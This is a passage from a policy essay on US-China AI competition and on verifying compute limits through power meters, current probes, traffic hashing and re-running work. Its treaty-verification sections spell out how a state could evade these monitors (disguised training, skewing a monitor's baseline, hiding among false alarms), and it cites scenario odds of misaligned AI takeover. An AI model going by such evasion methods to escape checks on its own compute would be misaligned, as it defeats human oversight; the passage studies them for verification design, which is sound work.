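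For dangers such as biological weapons, where a lead gives little protection, the violator's distance from the dangerous capability replaces L. If that capability lies three months beyond the best American models and China is eight months behind those models, China is 11 months away from it. If American models passed it six months ago, China is two months away, and no intelligence agency is likely to detect a violation that quickly.

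IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. The forecast looks about right, at least for hacking, since UK AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5.

Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead. Anyone who steals the leader's best model cuts the lead to almost nothing, regardless of what satellites observe, although they still need chips to run and improve the model. IFP expects foreign governments to try to steal the weights of any American model that can do AI research by itself, because they could use it to train their own models. That is presumably why Scher and Thiergart make cybersecurity a condition.

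Better protection wouldn't cost much by industry standards. IFP wants the government to build a prototype cluster that meets one of the top two of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. RAND estimates the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. But such a cluster protects only the models that stay inside it, and AI companies want to sell access to theirs. Inspectors in China wouldn't prevent theft either, because it would take place in America.

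### How large the lead is

IFP's estimate of about eight months is based on how far Chinese and open-weight models have trailed the frontier in the past. Other estimates are similar. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said China's top models were behind by "several months or more". UK AISI estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months. None of these figures covers secret models.

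The advantage from an eight-month lead depends on the task. IFP cites data from the research group METR showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means handling tasks about 2.2 times as long. IFP says hacking ability doubles about every five months, so the same lead would make it about three times as great.

The lead in computing power looks much bigger. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and that the United States has access to about ten times as much as China does. The second ratio is smaller because China also gets computing power through legal chip sales, smuggling, chips made abroad for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. Planned spending also suggests a large lead. Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft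 together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years.

A rough calculation shows why ten times the computing power might buy only eight months. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, as IFP suggests it may, and developers also use three times as many chips each year, the effective size of their training runs grows thirtyfold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips then trails by

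12 × log 10 ÷ log 30 ≈ 8 months.

The close match is partly luck, because the threefold growth is an assumption and distillation also affects the lead. But the calculation illustrates why a longer lead is hard to get. Each extra eight months requires another tenfold increase in the advantage, so a hundredfold advantage gives only about 16 months.

IFP is more hopeful. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the advantage well above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven more, according to an estimate from the US industry, which has an interest in the matter. IFP says the lead might exceed two years in the best case. Adding seven months to an eight-month lead gives only 15, so the "several months" from tighter controls would have to be at least nine, unless other policies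 also contributed.

Washington hasn't decided to attempt this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between robust enforcement of chip controls and a more transactional approach to China, and says a middle path is more likely than either. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

The next table shows the fastest pace the leader could tolerate from a violator, as a multiple of the normal frontier pace, assuming a response takes six months. The longest detection lag, 48 months, is about how long the United States took to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar.

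| Lead | Detected in 6 months | Detected in 12 months | Detected in 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (IFP's estimate for 2026) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 15 months (distillation stopped) | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 24 months (IFP's best case) | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

With today's lead and 12 months to detect a covert project, the United States is safe from a violator moving at less than 44% of the normal pace. Larsen guesses that a project would need about 35% of a leading developer's computing power to reach that pace. If the leading American developer has a fifth of all American AI chips, and China has a tenth as many chips as the United States, China would have to divert about 70% of its chips to the covert project, which no government could hide.

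This result supports the lead argument more strongly than the search for small data centres would suggest. An eight-month lead may already be enough protection against a project whose only advantage is hidden chips, but it isn't enough against one that also has stolen weights, copied methods or AI that can do research by itself. The result depends heavily on one researcher's guess about how computing power affects progress, and on American agencies finding a large covert project within a year.

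### Restraint uses up the lead

If a leader with an eight-month lead pauses for six months while its rival continues at full speed, its lead shrinks to two months. IFP warns that enforcing limits only at home may disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and later resuming it from a worse position looks like a blunder. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but maintains that one country slowing down alone wouldn't work.

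Leicht prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast to go instead of stopping. In IFP's version, the government sets thresholds in advance for AI research that poses severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move people and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks capabilities could still improve much faster under such a policy than they do today. In the condition, pacing keeps g well above zero, so the lead shrinks more slowly.

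Hamamoto describes several tentative options for domestic regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. One would let American companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. China is about eight months behind, so American researchers would be using AI about as good as China's best. They would still have far more chips than Chinese researchers, but would lose the help of better models.

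Daniel Kokotajlo made a different suggestion to a Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and said that cutting this to something like 10% would slow the race significantly. If Larsen's guess applies, a fivefold cut would make research about 3.5 times slower. If China kept moving at the normal pace, it would then close an eight-month gap in about 11 months.

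Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project answers the worry about falling behind by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they distill would be less capable and fewer advanced algorithms would leak to them. If distillation really gains China seven months, much of its present speed depends on American progress. If the leader stopped, China would soon have nothing new to distill or copy, and s would fall.

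I find this plausible, but nobody has measured how much of it is true. It also assumes that the follower can't replace what it borrows with its own work. Chinese companies employ many good researchers, and their government might give them more chips if it saw the Americans stop.

### What the follower would want to know

Everything so far concerns American safety. Beijing would have to make a different calculation, and its result would probably be much worse.

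Suppose the best American models are nine months short of a capability that would decide the contest, and Beijing, too, needs 18 months to detect a covert project and respond. A secret American project would reach that capability nine months before Beijing could respond. The American lead gives Beijing no extra warning. It also rules out the simplest response, because China is too far behind to restore the balance just by resuming its own work. Export controls that widened the lead would make Washington feel safer about Chinese cheating, but they would leave Beijing with fewer ways to respond if the United States cheated.

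Chinese officials and commentators already suspect that safety talks could be a trap. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist recalls mentioning American-Soviet nuclear cooperation as a precedent during a conversation in Beijing, to which a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Two remarks can't establish how widespread this suspicion is, but they are consistent with what one would expect from the weaker party.

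The leading country may not want an agreement either. Daley points out that a state expecting lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring. In the example, intelligence alone is enough against a violator at full speed only if the lead exceeds 18 months. If American officials believed that a 12-month lead would already bring lasting dominance, any lead long enough to make inspectors unnecessary would also make those officials uninterested in an agreement. The lead argument works only if a country is safe without inspectors at a shorter lead than the one at which it expects lasting dominance, and nobody knows how long either lead is.

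Not everyone agrees that the leader loses interest. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Like the similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, this conclusion depends on whether a government expects to keep control of superintelligence, and the companies advising it will usually think they can.

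### Trading the lead for a deal

Even if a lead can't replace China's agreement, it might help the United States obtain it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to "throttle", or hold back, China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal.

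Others also see the lead as bargaining strength. IFP thinks a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations about global risks. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. This offer is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse. Beijing would also have to trust a promise that the United States would by then be strong enough to break.

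Thorbecke thinks safety talks can succeed only if the two governments keep them separate from the rest of their economic contest, and that existential risks can't become bargaining chips. It is hard to see how Washington could do this and also threaten to hold back Chinese AI. The disagreement is partly about aims. Thorbecke wants each government to understand what the other fears about AI, which China might accept without pressure. A limit on development would be a much larger concession for China.

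A threat to throttle could also speed up the response to a violation. If both governments knew in advance that a breach would cut off Chinese access to American chips and cloud services, the United States might respond in one month instead of six. With 12 months to detect a violation and an eight-month lead, it could then tolerate a violator moving at up to 62% of the normal pace, rather than 44%. The threat would not work, though, if the United States had already cut off everything it could, or if China had learned to do without American chips.

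To win Chinese consent, the United States would have to offer something, and the obvious offer is easier access to computing power. That would shorten the American lead, leaving the United States less able to rely on it in place of inspections. If China drew level, L would be zero, and American intelligence would have to catch violations almost immediately. An agreement that promised China equality would therefore need more joint verification as time went on.

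### Opening only one side

The United States could also try to reassure Beijing by letting Chinese inspectors into its data centres to look for cheating. It could ask for less access in return because its lead would protect it if China cheated.

American proposals for transparency would help only a little with verification. IFP wants AI companies to publish how they divide their computing power between training, other research and commercial use, and how far their unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Chinese analysts could compare those figures with their own satellite estimates. IFP thinks this would give away little, because frontier companies in both countries probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts.

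IFP's proposed disclosures would still leave Beijing with most of its doubts. They would be voluntary, and companies could withhold some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, which are exactly what Beijing would worry about. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but the reports would go confidentially to the US Department of Commerce. Neither the disclosures nor the reports would cover a secret government project. IFP designed its proposals to inform Americans, so they shouldn't be faulted for failing to satisfy China.

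There is a precedent for a strong state moving first. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of the short-range nuclear weapons it kept abroad and at sea. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Neither country gained any right to check on the other. The United States could accept the risk because it still had thousands of long-range weapons. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

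Bush's initiative worked reasonably well because both governments wanted to get rid of those weapons anyway. Withdrawing artillery shells without foreign inspectors is also much easier than convincing a rival that no secret training run is under way. To convince China, the United States would have to let Chinese staff or devices into data centres that held the weights of its best models. If China copied the weights, the United States would lose the lead that had made the one-sided arrangement safe for Americans.

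### Winning, or stopping together

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should use its lead to win. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, an agreement would in practice bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. They recommend denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent as broadly as possible, and developing AI as fast as possible at home.

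They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible against a hostile regime. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and the inventory would look the same to an inspector either way. This is a good objection to a ban on certain uses of AI, but a much weaker one to the example agreement, which limits the amount of computation whatever its purpose.

Their preferred policy of denial also has an enforcement problem. As evidence that current controls leak, they cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think reaching ten would require proper policies. A government that relied on denial would need much the same intelligence about hidden chips as one that relied on a treaty. Their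 point about American courts can also be used against them. If Chinese leaders believe that American companies obey American law, Beijing has some assurance of American compliance before any inspection.

MIRI, which published Scher and Thiergart's report, fears that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore argues for an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. A lead is of limited use under such a halt, because the leading country must stop too, possibly for decades. If other countries kept working at the normal pace, they would close a two-year lead in two years.

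A halt might slow AI progress, however. In *AI 2040*'s version, called Plan S, the United States and China ban research into better algorithms and track most AI chips. AI research becomes taboo, talented people leave the field, and progress runs at least ten times slower than before. A distance that once took eight months to cover would then take at least 80. Verification by unilateral intelligence would be fairly easy, but only because joint measures had already slowed everyone down. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than its own plan, but still expects that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

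### What *AI 2040* adds

*AI 2040* contrasts its recommended verified deal, Plan A, with several ways of using or wasting a lead. Its plans have the same letters as Greenblatt's and are roughly similar. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, compared them in a supplement, assuming that the United States attempts each from early 2029. The table is based on Hamamoto's summary. A "misaligned" AI has goals its developers didn't intend. The slowdown column shows how much longer each plan takes, compared with the race, to get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

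| Plan | What happens | Slowdown compared with racing | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Writers' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | US and China make a verified deal | About 5 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the lead on safety | 1–2 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US slows down by domestic regulation | About 6 months | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company spends part of its lead | About 1 month | 40% | 10–20% |
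| D | Companies race | None | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan C+ is closest to the argument for restraint by domestic law, and Lifland expects it to gain about six months. Sabotage gains more time but brings a high risk of war. On these figures, a lead helps a little, but even the most aggressive way of using it gains less than half as much time as a deal would.

In the narrative, American reluctance to admit inspectors undermines the alternatives. Under Plan B, other countries ask how they can check American compliance and get no satisfactory answer, because the United States will not allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Under Plan C, China insists on verifying any deal for itself, and the United States refuses. The leading American company pauses anyway, but only until its competitors and China begin to catch up.

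Writing a scenario is a decent way to find a missing step like this. A short policy paper can propose that the United States restrain itself and reach an understanding with China, but someone describing the negotiations month by month must also decide what the Americans do when the Chinese ask to see the data centres. The scenario doesn't prove that real talks would fail over the same request, because its writers decided how both governments would behave. A real president might let inspectors in, or China might settle for less.

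The scenario is much weaker evidence about the odds. Lifland has little confidence in the precise numbers, but a good deal of confidence that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the recommended scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally. Larsen says that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth. Someone who favours restraint backed by a two-year lead could reasonably ask for a 90-page scenario in which America carries out that plan equally well.

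The estimates also vary more between writers than between plans. Under Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Greenblatt's figure implies about an 80% chance of avoiding one, and no writer gives Plan A more than 81%. The two sets of estimates come from different parts of the project and may not be strictly comparable. But for someone with Greenblatt's views, a verified deal might add very little protection against misaligned takeover. It could still matter for other reasons, such as avoiding war or preventing one company or government from gaining too much power.

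*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says the risk of the agreement breaking down seems bigger than the risk from covert projects. If so, the argument from a large lead mainly addresses the smaller risk. An eight-month lead might give American agencies enough time to find a hidden data centre, but it wouldn't persuade a Chinese government to stay in an agreement it had no way to check.

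## What joint inspection adds and what it reveals

If the Chinese government wanted to check American compliance for itself, it would already know where most of the large American data centres are, but not what they compute. American analysts have the same problem with Horinger. To learn more, each country needs some access to the other's sites, and every form of access exposes some information the host would rather protect.

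| Form of access | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts by inspectors | The most computation a site could do | Layout, suppliers, security | Available now | Staff |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did, and perhaps what kind | Work schedules, perhaps model designs | Tests on single chips | Probes and guards at every site |
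| Network taps | Whether the owner's records match the data that went in and out | Little, if only fingerprints reach the monitors | Designs and early pilots | Storing all the traffic |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether the recorded work was what the owner said | The sample, but only to a secure computer | Works for using models, not yet for training them | A cluster both sides trust |
| Reports signed by chips | Which programs ran | Little, unless the chip is compromised | Years away | New chips |

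### What inspectors can see

Governments could start inspecting sites almost at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would only need to compare a random sample of the chips' serial numbers with the owner's list. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

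A chip count puts an upper limit on the computation a site could have done. Five thousand B200s need about 230 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so a site of that size that opened six months ago can't have completed one by itself. A site with 40,000 needs only 29 days, so inspectors can learn very little from the count about whether it has completed one.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, even someone standing beside the machine can learn almost nothing about the work it is doing. The strictest audits anyone has proposed would add surprise visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Miles Brundage and colleagues, who described such audits, consider them not yet feasible.

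### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every computation uses energy, so a trusted meter on the power supply limits how much work an owner can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how high that limit is. The same operation can take more or less energy, depending on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. An owner can therefore do the declared work as efficiently as possible, let the monitors assume that it took more energy, and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving out an allowance for idle power and other overheads, the most that the energy readings would permit is

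hidden work = declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose the declared work uses half of the chips' capacity and takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation takes at least 0.5. The owner could then hide work equal to half of the chips' capacity. That work would exactly fill the chips' spare time, which also limits how much the owner can hide.

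Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work can use a less precise number format, which the chips process faster. Perhaps no real schedule could reach this limit, but they found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times capacity while its total energy use matched that of the declared work. The limit fell to 0.059 times capacity under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included re-running the declared work.

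That is still too much for the example agreement. A site with 40,000 B200s has a peak capacity of about 10^20 operations a second. If the A100 results carried over, its owner could complete a forbidden run undetected in about 28 days using 0.41 of that capacity, or in about 196 days using 0.059. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the run would take about 17 days using 0.059 of capacity.

### Recognising training from its electrical current

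A faster instrument may show what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, chips regularly pause to update the model's weights, which lowers their power draw. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their software could distinguish training, inference (the use of a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording, even for models that were new to it.

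They then disguised the training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small, partial updates into a stream of ordinary inference, and was caught only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording a chip doing approved work and having software flag anything different, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid within ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

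At the rate implied by the one false alarm, fitting the device to all 40,000 chips at a site would produce more than 100,000 false alarms a day. Monitors would do better to watch a few chips chosen at random. If a forbidden run used a quarter of the site's chips, 20 probes would have a 99.7% chance of being on at least one of them, as long as the owner couldn't tell which probes were live. Those probes would produce about 55 false alarms a day. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the estimate comes from a single alarm.

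An owner can also attack the method before the monitoring starts. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second stretches of approved work, a little under half an hour. When 18 stretches of training, or 90 seconds, were added to that recording, the monitor could no longer detect one kind of hidden training, without any sign that anything was wrong. Somebody the monitors trust would therefore have to make sure that the owner does no training while they record the approved work.

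Neither experiment tested the probe against a state determined to evade it. Each used one chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a large commercial model. Kimpson did not try disguises that adapt to the detector, which an intelligence agency would try.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Monitors can also watch the data going in and out of a site without reading it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues' *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which a gateway device on every outside link hashes the traffic and sends the foreign monitors only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.

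Later, the monitors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a secure computer for checking. The owner can't predict which hashes will be picked, and can't alter the data without changing its hash, so a modest sample can expose misreporting. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The owner can also check on the monitors, by using a passive splitter to copy the light in the fibre that carries the hashes and confirming that nothing else is leaving.

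This design comes closer than any other to revealing only what the monitors need. The gateway stops the owner from secretly sending a trained model out through the cables, but because it sits at the edge of the site, it doesn't stop a forbidden run inside. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive that a technician could carry out in a pocket, so guards would have to search people as well as watch cables. The owner could also use the model on site.

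Gateways would help detect a training run split across several declared sites, which satellites can't do. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya's working draft of a complete US-Chinese system, a reader suggested checking that the hashes leaving one monitored site match those entering another. Cankaya called training across sites a tricky edge case and expected bigger data centres to make it unnecessary. Honest companies may then have no need to split a run, but a violator might still do so to keep each site under the threshold.

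Nobody has built the full gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps on the connections between chips would observe training directly, but they are harder to make. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions, including whether the signal needs amplifying after a splitter and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time.

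### Doing the work again

The secure computer checks a record by repeating the work and comparing the results. But computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that correct work may therefore fail to match when an auditor repeats it on other hardware. A cheat could then blame rounding for a mismatch that cheating caused.

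Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference with standard software on Nvidia chips could be reproduced bit for bit as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together were the same. Only the number of requests varies during normal operation, so the owner has to log one extra number for each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds up results in whatever order they arrive, but owners could replace that software. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its reproducible version of the central calculation runs at 95–98% of the usual speed.

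The example agreement limits training, though. Checking inference is still useful, because an owner who can prove that the chips spent nearly all their time serving customers also shows that they had little time for anything else. For a declared training run, the owner would have to save the weights regularly so that monitors could repeat the training between two saves. Saving two terabytes every hour for 29 days would take about 1.4 petabytes, which a large data centre could easily store. Reproducing the calculations is harder. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that training software isn't reproducible by default, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests for code and data that an owner has designed to fool a partial re-run. Cankaya would begin with inference and audit finished models until checks on training are ready.

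### A data centre that both sides control

Neither country would send its secrets to the other's computer for checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both countries verify and that runs the checks without revealing the data. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that AI companies can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that spies and armed forces will use the computers that monitors have to check. Even so, they think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not today.

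In Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), the owner's chips first produce hashes of their work. The owner later brings the data to the neutral data centre, which confirms that the data matches the hashes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. Both governments can examine every byte of the testing program, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory. The monitors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon could itself contain dangerous information, and an owner who saw the test in advance could prepare the model to pass.

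OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated part of this with UK AISI and Anthropic, showing how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on each organisation's private data. Such demonstrations rely on technologies like confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to keep data secret while processing it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but warns that nobody designed it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

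### Reports signed by the chips

A chip could record its own work and sign the record with a secret key, so nobody could alter it later. Baker and colleagues think built-in features like this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also say owners might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

The signature shows which chip produced the report, but doesn't prove that the chip reports accurately. The United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of hardware verification methods that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, a manufacturer could alter a chip's chemical doping without changing its visible layout, and nobody could patch the flaw after installation.

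Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help verify compliance. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes using them to enforce limits on compute, and lists thirteen problems that researchers must solve first.

### Six layers, and how many exist

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues would combine six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed each layer so that a complete version could verify compliance by itself. If the layers were independent and each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time.

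But the first three layers barely exist, and a violation would get past the other three 12.5% of the time. Those three all depend on finding out what people know, so a small, loyal team could defeat them all at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

*AI 2040* would rely on network taps and repeated computation at its monitored sites. Amodo, an engineering company, is working on both. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source test version of part of the system, reports that Amodo rated only four of the 17 necessary engineering projects as active. The figures *Fides* gives for the rest don't quite add up, so the count is a rough guide at best.

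Another company, Lucid Computing, operates racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. This is the closest thing so far to a test against a state, but testers funded by a friendly government may have less time and money than a hostile intelligence service, and may be less willing to bribe a guard.

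At least the subject is no longer purely American and European. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues). They want to turn general aims into specific claims that somebody can check, and they discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The paper commits neither government to anything, and the researchers say that finding acceptable arrangements will require further work with public authorities and industry.

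### What the inspected side risks

A foreign monitoring device might also be used to spy. Researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even their weights, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. Recording less data could reduce this danger. The training detector worked nearly as well with one sample in 256, or about 39,000 samples a second instead of 10 million. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested how much a spy could still learn at the slower rate. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and both governments would want the result before allowing such devices in.

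Restricting how much data can leave a site protects large secrets better than small ones. A compromised device that smuggled out 1,000 bits a second would take about 500 years to send a two-terabyte model, but only a quarter of a second to send a 256-bit encryption key. A thief with the right key might get the model by another route.

The company's archive is another weak point. To answer the monitors' random checks, the company would have to keep its customers' requests and the model's replies for as long as the agreement required, when it might otherwise have deleted them. Hackers who got into the archive could read them all, including military secrets if the armed forces used the same site. Governments could keep military work at separate sites, but monitors would then have to decide what to do about those sites.

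Cankaya's draft says a hostile monitor might also recruit its own inspectors and guards as spies. It suggests that the inspected country could insist on teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. It argues that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has a harder task than an ordinary hacker, because one mistake exposes the whole scheme. It concedes, however, that a state could practise in private on a copy of the monitoring equipment until its attack worked reliably.

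Readers of the draft raised the good objection that fear of exposure works only if an alarm means cheating. If the system produces many false alarms, a violator can hide its activity among them and let the monitors learn to ignore it. Cankaya proposes testing the system for common errors beforehand and agreeing on steps that always end by identifying either a fault or bad faith. Nobody has worked out those steps, and two governments that disagree about an alarm could easily disagree about the outcome too.

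Another reader warned that making all computing reproducible would freeze companies' software and push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that inference is mostly reproducible already, and the reader accepted this but not the equivalent claim for training. The cost of monitoring creates a similar incentive to avoid it. The draft aims to keep that cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a site with $2 billion of chips and servers, that means less than $200 million, ideally less than $20 million.

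### From a suspicion to a visit

All these devices are useless at an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies have to find the site first. Inspectors can then check whether the agencies were right by carrying out a challenge inspection, which is a visit that one party demands to a place the other hasn't declared.

In the earlier example, satellite analysts flagged about eleven of 200 buildings, and about ten of those were harmless. If the agreement allowed three challenge inspections a year and inspectors chose from the list at random, they would have about a 27% chance of visiting the secret data centre. If they first visited any buildings where spies had found an order for AI servers, as in the same example, the chance would rise to about 58%. Better intelligence therefore makes a small number of visits more useful, and makes it less important whether the agreement allows three or seven.

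The inspectors would also need to see much less than at a declared site, because they would only have to establish whether the building contains a large number of AI chips. If it is a factory for submarine parts, its owners could cover the machines and let the inspectors look at the power supply, the cooling and anything the size of a server rack. A complying state would reveal few secrets by allowing the inspection, though it might still refuse for the reasons Iraq did.

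The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997. A country can delay inspectors' access for up to 108 hours after they arrive at its border, and it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or that the accused country would request an inspection of them in return.

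A delay of 108 hours would probably be acceptable for finding chips. Forty thousand B200s would fill more than 500 of the usual large racks, each weighing over a tonne, and a satellite would have a good chance of seeing the trucks that took them away. The delay is far too long for finding out what the chips did, because staff could copy the model and wipe the disks in an afternoon. A challenge inspection is therefore much more useful if having an undeclared cluster is itself a violation.

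A request to visit can also put an informant in danger. If only a few engineers knew about a building, their government would wonder who had talked. The inspecting side could hide its reason by asking to visit several other buildings too, but under a quota each extra visit would leave one fewer for more promising sites.

Access to declared sites can settle a suspicion more easily. If a power meter's readings for a given hour don't match the owner's records, monitors can ask for that hour's work to be re-run. Kimpson compares such a mismatch to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself mean that anyone broke the rules.

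### Cheaper forms of cooperation

States could also help each other's intelligence agencies without admitting inspectors. The simplest step is to exchange lists of data centres with their locations, power capacity and number of chips. A list gives analysts specific claims to check, although the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting doesn't replace external verification. If China left 5% of its sites off the list at random, and American analysts already knew of 40 sites, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 was missing from the list. Deliberate omissions are harder to catch, since China would leave out the sites it thought the Americans had not found.

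A ban on concealment would also impose little burden, provided it left out the ABM Treaty's loophole for current construction practices. The rule could require owners to keep cooling units and substations in the open, where satellites can count them. The INF Treaty went a little further and let each country ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters so that satellites could see inside. Companies would object less to an uncovered cooling tower than to a foreign engineer in the server hall. But as with any such rule, analysts with better satellites and software would learn more from the exposed equipment over time.

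Advance notice gives analysts a prediction to check. If the United States announced a 29-day training run at a particular site, Chinese analysts could see whether the site was operating during those weeks and whether another site of the same size was busy too. Notice of large chip shipments and planned shutdowns would explain some events that might otherwise look suspicious. None of this would show that an announced run stayed within its declared size, and a government that planned to cheat would give false notice.

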